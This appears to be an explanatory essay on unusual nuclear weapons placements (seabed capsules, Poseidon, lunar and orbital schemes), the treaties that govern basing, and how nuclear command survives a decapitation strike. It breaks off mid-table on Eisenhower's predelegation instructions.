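Orca would have hidden a missile in a capsule anchored to the coastal seabed. On a sonar command, the capsule would float to the surface, throw off its top and fire the missile. Engineers at General Dynamics came up with the idea in the early 1960s and successfully tested a quarter-scale version, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia May Have Revived the Idea of a Seabed Ballistic Missile Launcher* (2026). An Orca missile would have cost about a tenth as much as one on a submarine, including long-term operating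 costs.

The Pentagon's main technical objection to Orca was that the missile had to stay silent to remain hidden. Its owner could not check that it still worked without risking revealing its location, so the review called the system "intrinsically unreliable".

The owner could compensate for individual failures by buying more capsules. If each capsule had a 2 per cent chance of failing every month and none were repaired, about 62 per cent would still work after two years. For the price of 100 submarine missiles, the owner could buy 1,000 Orcas, of which about 620 would still work by then, and could raise a few at random to estimate the failure rate. A fault common to every capsule would be much more serious, especially if it appeared after the last inspection.

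Three other schemes in the review relied on water.

| Scheme | Planned force | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Small submarines near the US coast | About 50 boats, each with four MX missiles outside the hull | Each would have about one-seventieth of a Trident submarine's patrol area; a few nuclear explosions in deep water could create violent motion on the continental shelf and destroy every boat there |
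| Barges on rivers and coastal waters | About 1,400, each with one small missile | A modest increase in Soviet warheads could destroy nearly all of them; they would carry nuclear weapons through commercial traffic |
| Sea Sitter, a giant aircraft that lands on the ocean to save fuel | Four missiles on each aircraft | High seas, salt corrosion, trailing aircraft and high cost |

The Pentagon published the review to explain why it had chosen the 4,600 desert shelters, so it judged the alternatives against a plan it already favoured. It also rated the surface ships and Sea Sitter lower because their missiles could not hit hardened targets accurately. Counterforce requires that accuracy, but it matters much less to a country that wants only to threaten cities in retaliation. The objections about theft, trailing and false alarms apply whatever the targets are.

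### Has Russia put missiles on the seabed?

In May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR reported that Russia was working on a secret project to place ballistic missiles on the seabed, several hundred metres down, and activate them remotely. *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) summarises their investigation. The missile, Skif, reportedly has a range of up to several thousand kilometres and is a version of the Sineva, which Russia's older missile submarines carry. The *Zvezdochka*, a 96-metre ship with heavy cranes, may handle the equipment, and the *Sarov*, a special submarine, may help.

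The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. The broadcasters relied on Western intelligence sources, satellite images, scientific databases and interviews. Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of Russia's air and space forces, had said in 2017 that Skif missiles were already part of the Russian arsenal. But NATO and the Russian defence ministry declined to comment, and nobody has published proof that a nuclear missile is on the seabed.

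Helge Adrians, a German naval officer, told the broadcasters that seabed missiles would be hard to neutralise and would reduce the need for submarines and crews. Russia has reason to want that. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that its newest missile submarines have each taken about eight years to build and deliver, and several are late.

The reported plan would keep the missiles in Russia's own coastal waters, which the Seabed Treaty does not cover. Russian forces could guard them more easily there than in the open ocean, but NATO would also have a much smaller area to search, and it could use the movements of one unusual ship to work out where to start.

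### Poseidon and the problem of recall

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia designed to cross an ocean and strike a coastal target with a nuclear warhead. It is 24 metres long and has a reported range of 10,000 km and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). Nilsen calls it a second-strike weapon because Russia would use it after the first exchange of warheads.

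Russia began underwater trials of its Poseidon drone in December 2018 and apparently abandoned one in November 2022. In late October 2025, Vladimir Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the drone's nuclear power plant had started and run for a time. Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone* notes that the announcement left several abilities unproven, including accurate navigation across an ocean, quiet running and reliable command in deep water.

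As of March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues did not believe that Poseidon was operational. One special submarine, the *Belgorod*, has been in service since 2022. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of a class designed for the weapon, began sea trials on 17 August 2026. Each can reportedly carry six Poseidons.

Depth protects the torpedo from most anti-submarine weapons, but it also cuts off radio. A radio wave in seawater loses about 63 per cent of its strength over a distance δ, in metres, of roughly:

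δ = 250/√f

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 20,000 hertz, a typical frequency for messages to submarines, δ is less than 2 metres. Russia also has a transmitter that works at about 82 hertz, for which δ is 28 metres. At a depth of 1,000 metres even that signal would have less than a thousand-trillionth of its strength at the surface.

To receive an order, a Poseidon would have to rise, trail a very long antenna or listen for a sound signal. Rising makes it easier to find, and an enemy can drown out a sound signal with noise. The enemy can also block a real recall, even if codes stop it from sending a false one.

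The designers must therefore decide in advance what the torpedo does if no message arrives. If it continues to its target, the government may be unable to stop it. If it turns back or shuts down, an enemy can defeat it by blocking the signals. Russia has not said which it has chosen.

The long journey makes the choice more important. At 130 km an hour, a commonly reported top speed, a Poseidon would take a little over three days to travel 10,000 km and would be very noisy. At a quieter 10 km an hour, it would take about six weeks. If the two governments agreed a ceasefire during the journey, the torpedo could still destroy a city. If Russia sent Poseidons out during a crisis to wait near the American coast, a lost recall message could start a war that both governments had avoided.

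Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, raises the same problem in the air. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025) reports that the missile made its first successful long-range flight on 21 October 2025, a few days before the Poseidon test. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) suggests that Russia could launch such missiles when it expected an attack, so that the enemy could not destroy them on the ground. But a rival who detected nuclear weapons in the air might not believe that they were only waiting.

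The same paper finds that Russia could already retaliate without Burevestnik and describes Poseidon as one of a series of "prestige weapons". That is persuasive for now, because Russia has many other missiles that can reach the United States. Poseidon would matter more if American missile defences became far better, since those defences cannot stop a torpedo.

### Two days from the Moon

In January 1958 Brigadier General Homer Boushey of the US Air Force argued that the Moon would be an ideal base for retaliation. If the Soviet Union attacked the base first, the United States would see the launch and have at least two days' warning, because the attack would take that long to arrive. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States first, missiles from the Moon would destroy the Soviet Union about 48 hours later.

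The physics is sound. On the path that needs the least energy, a flight from low Earth orbit to the Moon takes:

T = π√(a³/μ)

Here a is half the long axis of the elliptical path, about 195,000 km, and μ measures the strength of the Earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². This gives a trip of about five days. The Apollo crews used more fuel and took about three, and a still more powerful rocket could match Boushey's figure.

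Boushey's reasoning assumes the attack would start from Earth. If the Soviet Union had put its own missiles on the Moon or in orbit around it, the warning time could have shrunk to an hour or less. Boushey's base would also have been at a fixed, known place and would have needed supplies from Earth, so an enemy could have slowly disabled it by stopping the supply rockets.

Command would have been difficult too. A radio signal reaches the Moon in 1.3 seconds, but a first strike might destroy the transmitters and everyone with the authority to use them. The crew would then have had to decide alone whether to retaliate, based on what they could see of the Earth.

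A 1959 US Army study estimated that a twelve-person lunar outpost would cost about $6 billion and take until late 1966. By then the United States had dozens of Polaris submarines, which were closer, cheaper and easier to supply. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned military bases on the Moon.

### Bombs in partial and full orbits

The Soviet Union deployed a weapon that used space to gain surprise rather than to keep the weapon safe. The missile was designed to put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed one circuit of the Earth. The warhead could reach the United States from the south, behind most US warning radars. This route took about an hour, roughly twice as long as a direct flight, but the radars might not detect the warhead until the end of its flight.

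The Soviet Union kept 18 of these missiles in silos in Kazakhstan from the late 1960s until the early 1980s. They were less accurate than ordinary missiles, and new American satellites could detect the heat of their launch, so they lost most of their advantage. They did little to make Soviet retaliation more certain, because they were as exposed to attack as any other missile in a silo.

The Pentagon's 1980 review considered an orbital scheme that would give the president time to find out whether a warning of attack was real. On warning, the United States would launch warheads from existing silos into orbit, where they could stay for 15 days on batteries. If the warning was real, a radio command would send the warheads down to their targets. If it was false, they would come down in the ocean, where ships would try to recover them.

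Launching the warheads into orbit would have been an ingenious alternative to launch on warning, because it would have saved the missiles without immediately starting a nuclear war. It would also have been cheap. But Soviet radars would have detected a mass launch, and the Soviet Union could not have known that the warheads were meant to stay in orbit. It could also have used a false alarm to trick the United States into emptying its silos, then attacked the warheads or their radio links in space.

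Even in orbit, the warheads would not always have been in position to strike. A warhead in low orbit circles the Earth every 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so it passes near a given target only a few times a day. After 15 days, the president would have had to use the warheads or bring them down.

American officials have more recently accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Kristensen and colleagues report that a Russian satellite suspected of being linked to the project appeared to be spinning out of control in April 2025. Such a weapon would not help Russia's launchers survive, but it could damage the satellites that other countries use to detect attacks and send orders.

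### What happens when no order arrives

Distance and concealment protect a launcher, but they also separate it from the people who control it.

| Launcher | People with it | How an order arrives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile ship | Crew and guards | Radio | The ship can turn back, but a fired missile cannot |
| Floating or seabed missile | None | Radio or sonar | A ship can collect it, unless someone else gets there first |
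| Poseidon after launch | None | Radio near the surface, or sound | Only if a signal gets through |
| Moon base | A small crew | Radio | Possible during the two-day flight if the missile carries a receiver |
| Warhead in orbit | None | Radio | A command can bring it down in the ocean |

An enemy that cannot find a crewless launcher can still try to destroy the transmitter that commands it. The owner could respond by programming the launcher to fire if it loses contact, which would make it a small dead hand system. Soviet planners considered a similar rule for Perimeter's command rockets and rejected it.

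Suppose 100 seabed missiles each receive a daily signal to hold fire, and each launches if it misses three in a row. If each receiver misses 1 per cent of its signals at random, the chance that at least one missile launches by mistake is about 3.6 per cent a year. Waiting for seven missed signals makes that risk negligible, but only if the faults are random. A transmitter that broke down for a week could cause all 100 missiles to launch.

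The owner can avoid this by requiring a positive order to fire, but this leaves the force vulnerable to an attack on its communications. The owner can instead put people with the missiles, but on the seabed the crew would need air, food and a pressure hull, which would eliminate most of the savings over a submarine.

Horowitz and colleagues predicted that insecure nuclear states would accept more automation, including uncrewed launchers that can stay deployed for long periods. North Korea fits this prediction. In March 2023 it said it had tested Haeil, an underwater drone for nuclear attacks on ports and ships, and that the drone had spent more than 59 hours underwater before detonating a test warhead.

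## Which placements does international law forbid?

Different rules govern whether a state may keep nuclear weapons on foreign soil, in certain regions, on the seabed or in space. No single treaty covers them all, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. The most direct restriction on foreign bases expired in February 2026.

### Strategic weapons on foreign soil

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited their intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Under Article IV(11), these weapons "shall not be based outside the national territory" of their owner, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010). Submarines could still pass through foreign waters and visit foreign ports, and bombers could stay abroad temporarily if their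 owner notified the other side.

Article IV(2) of New START allowed deployed launchers for submarine missiles only on ballistic missile submarines, which ruled out merchant ships and the seabed. The treaty's list of Russian missiles included the RSM-54 family, to which the Sineva belongs. If Russia had deployed Skif, the reported seabed version of the Sineva, while the treaty was in force, it would probably have broken this rule, even in its own coastal waters. The first START treaty, which expired in 2009, had explicitly banned seabed launchers.

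New START never bound France or China, and it left out shorter-range weapons such as the American bombs in Europe. A 2022 US review estimated that Russia had up to 2,000 non-strategic warheads, none of which the treaty limited, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. The treaty's caps also did not cover Poseidon or Burevestnik.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was stricter because it banned the missiles it covered at home as well as abroad. The United States and Russia abandoned it in 2019, according to PBS's *Russia's nuclear-capable Oreshnik missiles now in active service, Moscow says*.

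Russia's Oreshnik missile in Belarus has a range close to the line between the two treaties. Both speakers on the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) called the deployment a violation of New START. The best argument for their view is that Oreshnik probably derives from the Yars, which the treaty covered. But the Belarusian defence ministry gives Oreshnik's range as up to 5,000 km, and New START counted a land-based missile as intercontinental only above 5,500 km, so the violation is doubtful if the ministry's figure is right. The missile also arrived only about seven weeks before the treaty expired.

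### Has anything replaced New START?

Nothing has replaced the ban on foreign bases. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, and Trump called this a "good idea". But the United States had not formally replied when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. The Kremlin confirmed reports that negotiators had discussed a six-month understanding, but American officials did not.

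Even if both sides keep to the limits, they only cap numbers, such as 1,550 deployed warheads, so an intercontinental missile in Belarus would count the same as one in Siberia. Lewis also pointed out that Putin's offer dropped the treaty's definitions and verification, so each government can decide what to count.

Washington had declined by August to discuss extending the limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Рябков* (2026) reported that on 20 October Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, saw no basis for resuming arms-control talks. The Shenzhen declaration a month later contains no commitment on bases either (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

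### Does hosting break the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Almost every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Article I bars the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". Article II bars the other members from receiving either.

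The dispute is about the word "transfer" in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it means moving a weapon from one place to another, stationing American bombs in Germany or Russian warheads in Belarus breaks the treaty. If it means handing over possession or control, basing weapons abroad is lawful as long as the owner keeps control. Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, finds support for both meanings in an ordinary dictionary. The treaty's purpose does not settle the matter, because governments also disagree about whether basing a weapon abroad counts as spreading it.

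#### The case that hosting is lawful

The United States has shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies in some form since 1954, and now keeps about 100 bombs in five allied countries. In April 1967 American officials told the allies that the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty did not deal with such deployments. They argued that the United States would not transfer the weapons or control of them before a decision to go to war, "at which time the treaty would no longer be controlling".

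Colangelo's *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (2025) reports that Soviet negotiators knew about NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements and did not object to the American interpretation. Ifri's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) concludes that the two superpowers worked together on wording that would accommodate NATO. Colangelo judges the arrangements lawful and concludes that Russia's weapons in Belarus must therefore be lawful too.

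The historical argument is strong evidence of what Washington and Moscow intended, but weaker evidence of what other states accepted. According to IEER (2000), an American research institute, most of the states that signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, could not have seen the American interpretation until at least nine days later. Hayashi, in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited*, finds that acceptance of that interpretation has since weakened.

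#### Vetoes, pilots and war

Colangelo also admits two weaknesses in the American position: a host with a "dual key" can refuse to let the weapons leave its territory, and the power to block a launch looks like some degree of control. Defenders reply that the veto comes from the host's sovereignty over its land, but Colangelo finds this unconvincing because states can sign such rights away. A firm veto protects the host from being drawn into a nuclear war but weakens the legal case for having the weapons there.

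The other weakness concerns the allied pilots who would drop American bombs in a war. Hood thinks the treaty clearly prohibits handing them the weapons. Its text has no wartime exception, and a member must give three months' notice to leave. If Hood is right, an ally could not lawfully take over a bomb in time to answer a surprise attack. The United States maintains that the treaty would no longer apply by then, and no court has ruled on the question.

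Hood thinks Articles I and II cannot settle whether the other disputed practices, including peacetime basing and training, are legal. She suggests that opponents rely instead on Article VI, which commits members to pursue nuclear disarmament, and argues that hosting has become incompatible with that duty. This argument avoids the dispute over "transfer", but Article VI is a promise to negotiate, so nuclear-armed states are unlikely to accept that it requires them to remove particular weapons.

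A deployment is easiest to defend legally when only the owner's crews handle the weapons, as in France's plan for its Rafales. In December 2025 the Belarusian defence minister, Viktar Khrenin, claimed that Belarus could choose Oreshnik's targets on its own. The Russian state news agency TASS withdrew the statement as "erroneous", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Liable for Oreshnik but Lacks Control*. The withdrawal suits Russia politically and removes a piece of evidence that Moscow had handed over control.

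#### Russia's changing position

After the Cold War, Russia demanded that every state bring its nuclear weapons back to its own territory, according to PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute. In 2015, Russia accused NATO of violating both articles (quoted in Alberque 2017). In 2023, Putin defended the deployment in Belarus by saying that the Americans had done the same for decades. Yet Russia again objected to NATO's nuclear sharing in its 2026 report to the treaty's members, according to IDSA's *2026 NPT Review Conference*.

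China also wants the United States to stop building alliances around nuclear sharing, ThePrint reported in April 2026. NATO (2026) answers that its arrangements are older than the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were well known during the negotiations. The treaty's review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. But the main obstacle was wording about Iran, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

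The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, explicitly forbids its members to allow any "stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons on their territory. More than 70 states have joined, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has. NATO says the treaty does not change the legal obligations of NATO members, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO defends nuclear deterrence while blasting Russia and China* (2026).

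### Regions that exclude nuclear weapons

Five treaties have created nuclear-weapon-free zones in Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Their members promise not to let anyone station nuclear weapons on their land.

The Latin American treaty has no rule on transit, and the other four let each member decide whether to admit visiting foreign ships and aircraft that may be carrying nuclear weapons. Australia, a member of the South Pacific zone, can therefore receive American bombers, but it cannot let the United States store nuclear bombs there for them. Repeated short visits could provide much of the military value of a permanent base without clearly breaking the treaty.

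Outside powers accept obligations only through separate protocols, in which they mainly promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. All five recognised nuclear powers have ratified the protocol for Latin America. The United States has signed but not ratified those for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia. For decades none of the five signed the protocol for Southeast Asia, partly because that zone extends over waters where their navies operate.

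The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and nuclear explosions south of 60 degrees latitude. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel has joined. The treaty preserves the freedom of the high seas, so missile submarines may still sail in the Southern Ocean.

### The seabed, the open sea and space

The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids its members to place nuclear weapons or their launchers on the seabed more than 12 nautical miles (22 km) from a coast. Within that distance, the ban does not apply to the coastal state itself, so it would not cover Skif in Russian coastal waters. The United States, Russia, Britain, China and India are members, but France never joined.

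The ban covers weapons fixed to the seabed or resting on it. A missile drifting in the water, as in the American Hydra scheme, is not covered. Neither is a submarine, even one that settles on the bottom for a while, at least in the American interpretation. A Poseidon crossing the ocean would also be outside the ban, but one that Russia parked on the deep seabed to wait for orders would be much harder to defend as legal.

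Missile submarines have freedom of navigation on the high seas. The law of the sea generally requires them to surface and show their flag within 12 nautical miles of another state's coast, although they may stay submerged when passing through an international strait. A navy can therefore keep nuclear weapons close to an adversary without a host country, a treaty or an announcement.

All nine nuclear-armed states have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids them to place nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on the Moon or "station such weapons in outer space in any other manner". The treaty does not forbid missiles that only pass through space on their way to a target. The American government accepted in 1967 that the Soviet partial-orbit weapon did not break the treaty, because its warhead would come down before completing an orbit. The 1980 American scheme to leave warheads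 in orbit for 15 days would clearly have broken it.

In 2024 the United States, which suspected Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, proposed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia vetoed it. The treaty remains in force, but it does not provide for inspecting satellites before launch.

### What a host's own laws can do

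A host country that bans nuclear weapons under its own law can also lift the ban by itself. In February 2022 Belarus held a referendum on a new constitution that dropped its commitment to keep its territory free of nuclear weapons. Hood notes that this change allowed for the Russian warheads that arrived in 2023. Belarusian law was therefore no obstacle when the Oreshnik missile arrived later.

Japan's ban is a political commitment rather than a law. Since 1967 its governments have followed three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. In November 2025 Japanese media reported that the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, was considering a review of the third principle. Such a review could make it easier for American ships carrying nuclear weapons to call at Japanese ports.

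In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer under its ban on nuclear weapons because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried any. The United States suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand the following year, but New Zealand kept the ban and wrote it into law in 1987. A domestic ban can be more effective than a treaty because the host controls its own ports and does not need the weapons' owner to agree.

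### Law, cost and politics

States have mostly kept to the rules against placements that few of them wanted. Antarctica would be a poor place for a missile base because Moscow is almost 13,000 km from the edge of the treaty area, beyond the range of a Trident II. Basing missiles on the Moon was too expensive. The United States and Russia can hit each other with intercontinental missiles launched from their own territory, so neither needs to base them in an ally's. The end of Article IV(11) has therefore changed less than it might seem.

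Governments have usually written or changed the rules to allow the placements they valued. The Seabed Treaty does not ban nuclear weapons on submarines, and the NPT's drafters accommodated the US nuclear bombs based in other NATO countries. Belarus changed its constitution so that it could host Russian nuclear weapons.

Law has usually influenced the form of a deployment, such as who commands the weapons and how long they stay, more than whether it happens. The INF Treaty is the best exception. It led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles, many of them already deployed, and kept that class of weapon out of Europe for about three decades. Politics made the treaty possible and later ended it, but while it lasted, inspections and precise definitions made it difficult to put the missiles back quietly.

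| Placement | Rule | Whom it binds | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic weapons at foreign bases | New START banned them | United States and Russia | No, expired February 2026 |
| Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range, anywhere | INF Treaty banned them | United States and Russia | No, ended 2019 |
| Nuclear weapons in a non-nuclear host state | NPT bans transfer of weapons or control | Nearly all states, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Yes, with its meaning in dispute |
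| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | No stationing; members generally decide on visits | Members, and outside powers that ratify a protocol | Yes |
| Antarctica | No military bases or nuclear explosions | Members, including every nuclear-armed state but Israel | Yes |
| Seabed beyond 12 nautical miles | No nuclear weapons or launchers | Members, but not France | Yes |
| Orbit and the Moon | No nuclear weapons | Members, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Yes |
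| Submarines on the high seas | Freedom of navigation permits them | All states | Yes |

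## Who can give the order if the leaders are dead?

A missile submarine can hide for months, but its crew cannot retaliate without an order or authority to act alone. In the early 1980s John Steinbruner and Bruce Blair, both of the Brookings Institution, argued that strategists worried too much about whether weapons would survive a first strike and too little about whether anyone could still command them. Steinbruner drew attention to the problem in "Nuclear Decapitation" (*Foreign Policy*, winter 1981–82). His *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems* (1986) estimated that 1 to 5 per cent of either superpower's arsenal could disable the other's command system, and that 1 per cent was probably enough.

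Each side had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads at the time, so 1 per cent was about 100. Aiming two warheads at each of about 1,000 American missile silos would have taken 2,000, and the submarines at sea would still have escaped. In *Strategic Command and Control*, Blair (1985) concluded that the American command system was too weak for effective retaliation and that this weakness invited a Soviet first strike. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) put the number of warheads needed at a few dozen. Blair was a missile launch officer in Montana in 1973, in a capsule six storeys underground that hung from shock absorbers. He and his crewmate did not expect the capsule, or its links to headquarters, to survive a Soviet attack.

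The evidence supports a slightly narrower conclusion than Blair's. Steinbruner expected many individual weapons to survive, and American submarine crews could physically fire their missiles without a code from shore until the navy fitted locks in 1997. A Soviet attack on the command system might therefore have led to scattered, uncontrolled retaliation rather than none. Such retaliation would still have been a poor basis for deterrence, because no one could have limited or stopped it.

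Steinbruner also thought that fear of losing command could start a war. Leaders who believed that war was coming would have a strong reason to strike while they could still direct their forces. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the danger is now greater outside the United States, where other governments may take risky steps to protect their command systems.

### Always and never

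According to Narang (2020), the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never requirement. It is hard to meet. For example, a lock that needs a code from headquarters can stop a rogue crew, but it also stops a loyal crew from firing if headquarters no longer exists. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that elected civilians should control the decision. Giving generals the authority to fire helps with "always" but makes "never" and civilian control harder to ensure.

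A made-up example shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a president authorises several commanders to retaliate. Each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a first strike and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of wrongly ordering a launch. If there are n commanders and their fates are independent:

P(at least one survives) = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

P(at least one wrongful order in 40 years) = 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰ⁿ

| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one survives | Chance of a wrongful order in 40 years |
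|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 88% | 1.2% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 2.8% |
| 20 | Over 99.99% | 7.7% |

The first few commanders provide most of the benefit, while each extra one adds about the same risk of a wrongful order. Going from seven commanders to 20 raises the chance that at least one survives by less than one percentage point but nearly triples the chance of a wrongful order.

Requiring any two of the seven to agree would be much safer. There is a 94 per cent chance that at least two survive. Over the 40 years, the chance of two wrongful orders in the same year is about 1 in 120,000. But two survivors would have to contact each other after an attack on their communications.

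A government can also choose when to delegate. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that delegating the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line. Waiting reduces that danger but gives an enemy more time to cut communications with those commanders before the government delegates. Vipin Narang points out in the Institute for Security and Technology podcast *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* that every nuclear-armed state hands over the physical ability to use its weapons at some point, whether or not it also hands over the legal authority.

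### Successors and codes

The simplest precaution is to decide who takes over. If an American president dies, power passes to the vice president, then the Speaker of the House of Representatives, then the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then the members of the cabinet in a fixed order. The line has 18 people, but most of them work within a few kilometres of each other in Washington. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful would be ready to manage a nuclear war.

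Even senior officials have been unsure of the order of succession. In March 1964 Lyndon Johnson had no vice president, so the Speaker was next in line. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes of a White House meeting at which the participants assumed that power would go to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although three people were ahead of him in the line of succession.

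The alternative is to pass command down a military chain, from the defence secretary to the highest-ranking surviving officer and so on. Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian leaders or the courts would accept this. It could also create "multiple presidents", because a general who took command when communications failed might find, once they were restored, that somebody else had done the same.

A successor also has to reach the people who hold the launch codes. The president's codes only prove the president's identity. According to Blair, the military has always held the codes that make a launch order valid. About eight high-level command centres can send these codes to the crews, along with the codes that unlock the weapons. If none of these centres survived, a successor could do very little, even with full legal authority.

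Close advisers can also act while the president is alive. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, senior officials raised the alert level of American forces around the world while Richard Nixon slept. Blair, in his capsule that night, got out his launch keys without knowing that the president had not ordered the alert.

### Bunkers and aircraft

One way to protect a command centre is to bury it. Suppose all eight American centres were in bunkers and each warhead had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. Eight warheads would then have a 43 per cent chance of destroying them all, and 16 would have a 92 per cent chance. Digging deeper raises the number of warheads needed, but a bunker still needs antennas at the surface.

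A president would have about ten minutes to leave the White House safely, and could not easily confer with advisers while boarding a helicopter. According to the Federation of American Scientists, President Carter had his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, run unannounced evacuation drills, which revealed serious shortcomings.

An aircraft in flight is much harder to target than a headquarters on the ground. From February 1961 until July 1990, the US Air Force always kept a command post called Looking Glass in the air over the middle of the country. A general on board could send launch orders if the ground headquarters were destroyed. Blair, who also worked as a support officer for Looking Glass, thought it was the only command post with a decent chance of surviving a Soviet attack.

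Even so, he expected it to last between minutes and hours. Its most reliable radios had a short range. Its long-distance antenna, a wire about 5 km long, tended to jam as it unwound from the back of the plane. Studies also predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions, a burst of energy that damages electronics, would leave the pilot unable to steer. Engineers have since protected the electronics of command aircraft. But today's aircraft normally wait on the ground, so they need warning to escape a surprise attack.

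### Getting the order to a submarine

Very-low-frequency radio is the main way to reach a submarine that stays hidden. At patrol depth, the submarine picks up the signal through a long wire or a buoy trailed closer to the surface, and it can listen without transmitting anything that would reveal its position.

The radio link is slow, but a launch order is short. Blair gives its length as half a tweet, or about 140 characters. At 50 bits a second and 8 bits per character, it would take about 22 seconds to send.

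The transmitters are harder to protect. At 20,000 hertz, a radio wave is 15 km long, so an efficient antenna has to be enormous. The American station at Cutler, in Maine, uses towers about 300 metres high, which an enemy could find and destroy. As a backup, the navy flies the E-6B, an aircraft that trails a wire about 8 km long and circles tightly so that most of the wire hangs down. The E-6B can also relay orders to bombers and launch Minuteman missiles if their underground control centres fail.

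Until 1991 the United States also kept several Minuteman missiles in Missouri as backup command rockets, which carried radios. A crew would record the launch order and fire a missile, which would broadcast the order for up to half an hour. Unlike crews in the Perimeter system, the crews who received it still had to check its codes and fire their own weapons.

Satellites took over this work from command rockets. They last for years and carry far more traffic, but an enemy can study and jam them in peacetime. A command rocket can't be used for daily communication, but it transmits nothing an enemy could jam until it launches. The case for bringing these rockets back is stronger now that Russia and China are developing weapons against satellites.

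### Rebuilding the American network

The United States is replacing much of this equipment late. *The Three-Body Problem*, by the Washington defence research institute CSBA, describes the plans. The E-4B flying command centres date from the 1970s and are near the end of their service life. In April 2024 the Air Force gave Sierra Nevada Corporation a $13 billion contract to convert newer Boeing 747s as replacements, but CSBA found no date for the first to enter service. The Navy is keeping the E-6B, which it has flown since 1989, until 2038. Northrop Grumman won a $3.5 billion contract in December 2024 to develop a successor based on the C-130J transport aircraft.

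In April 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that modernising command, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion over ten years, about 8 per cent of the $946 billion it projected for all American nuclear forces. The launch of the first of a new generation of missile-warning satellites was delayed from 2025 to 2026 at the earliest.

Money is only part of the difficulty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commander of US Strategic Command has led the whole effort since 2018, but several organisations still share the responsibilities. Replacing analogue equipment with digital systems makes the network faster but gives hackers more ways in. Presidents' inconsistent attention may also explain the delays. In CSBA's history of the Cold War, presidents paid attention to command after a scare and lost interest when it passed.

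The network's performance is also hard to predict because no test can reproduce a nuclear attack on the whole system at once. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that American methods for estimating the reliability of command procedures may give commanders false confidence.

### Eisenhower's instructions

Under predelegation, leaders give commanders the authority to launch before a war begins, so retaliation doesn't depend on a working link between them. Feaver and Geers call this "essentially free" compared with hardening every command post and radio. President Truman rejected anything of the kind and kept the bombs in civilian custody because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one.

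Dwight Eisenhower moved away from this policy in stages. By the end of 1956 five senior commanders had advance authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence, where they would have only minutes to stop a bomber. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation that included retaliation, and officials spent more than two years drafting the detailed instructions. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes secret documents, summarises what the instructions allowed a senior commander to do.

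| Situation | What the commander could do |
|---|---|
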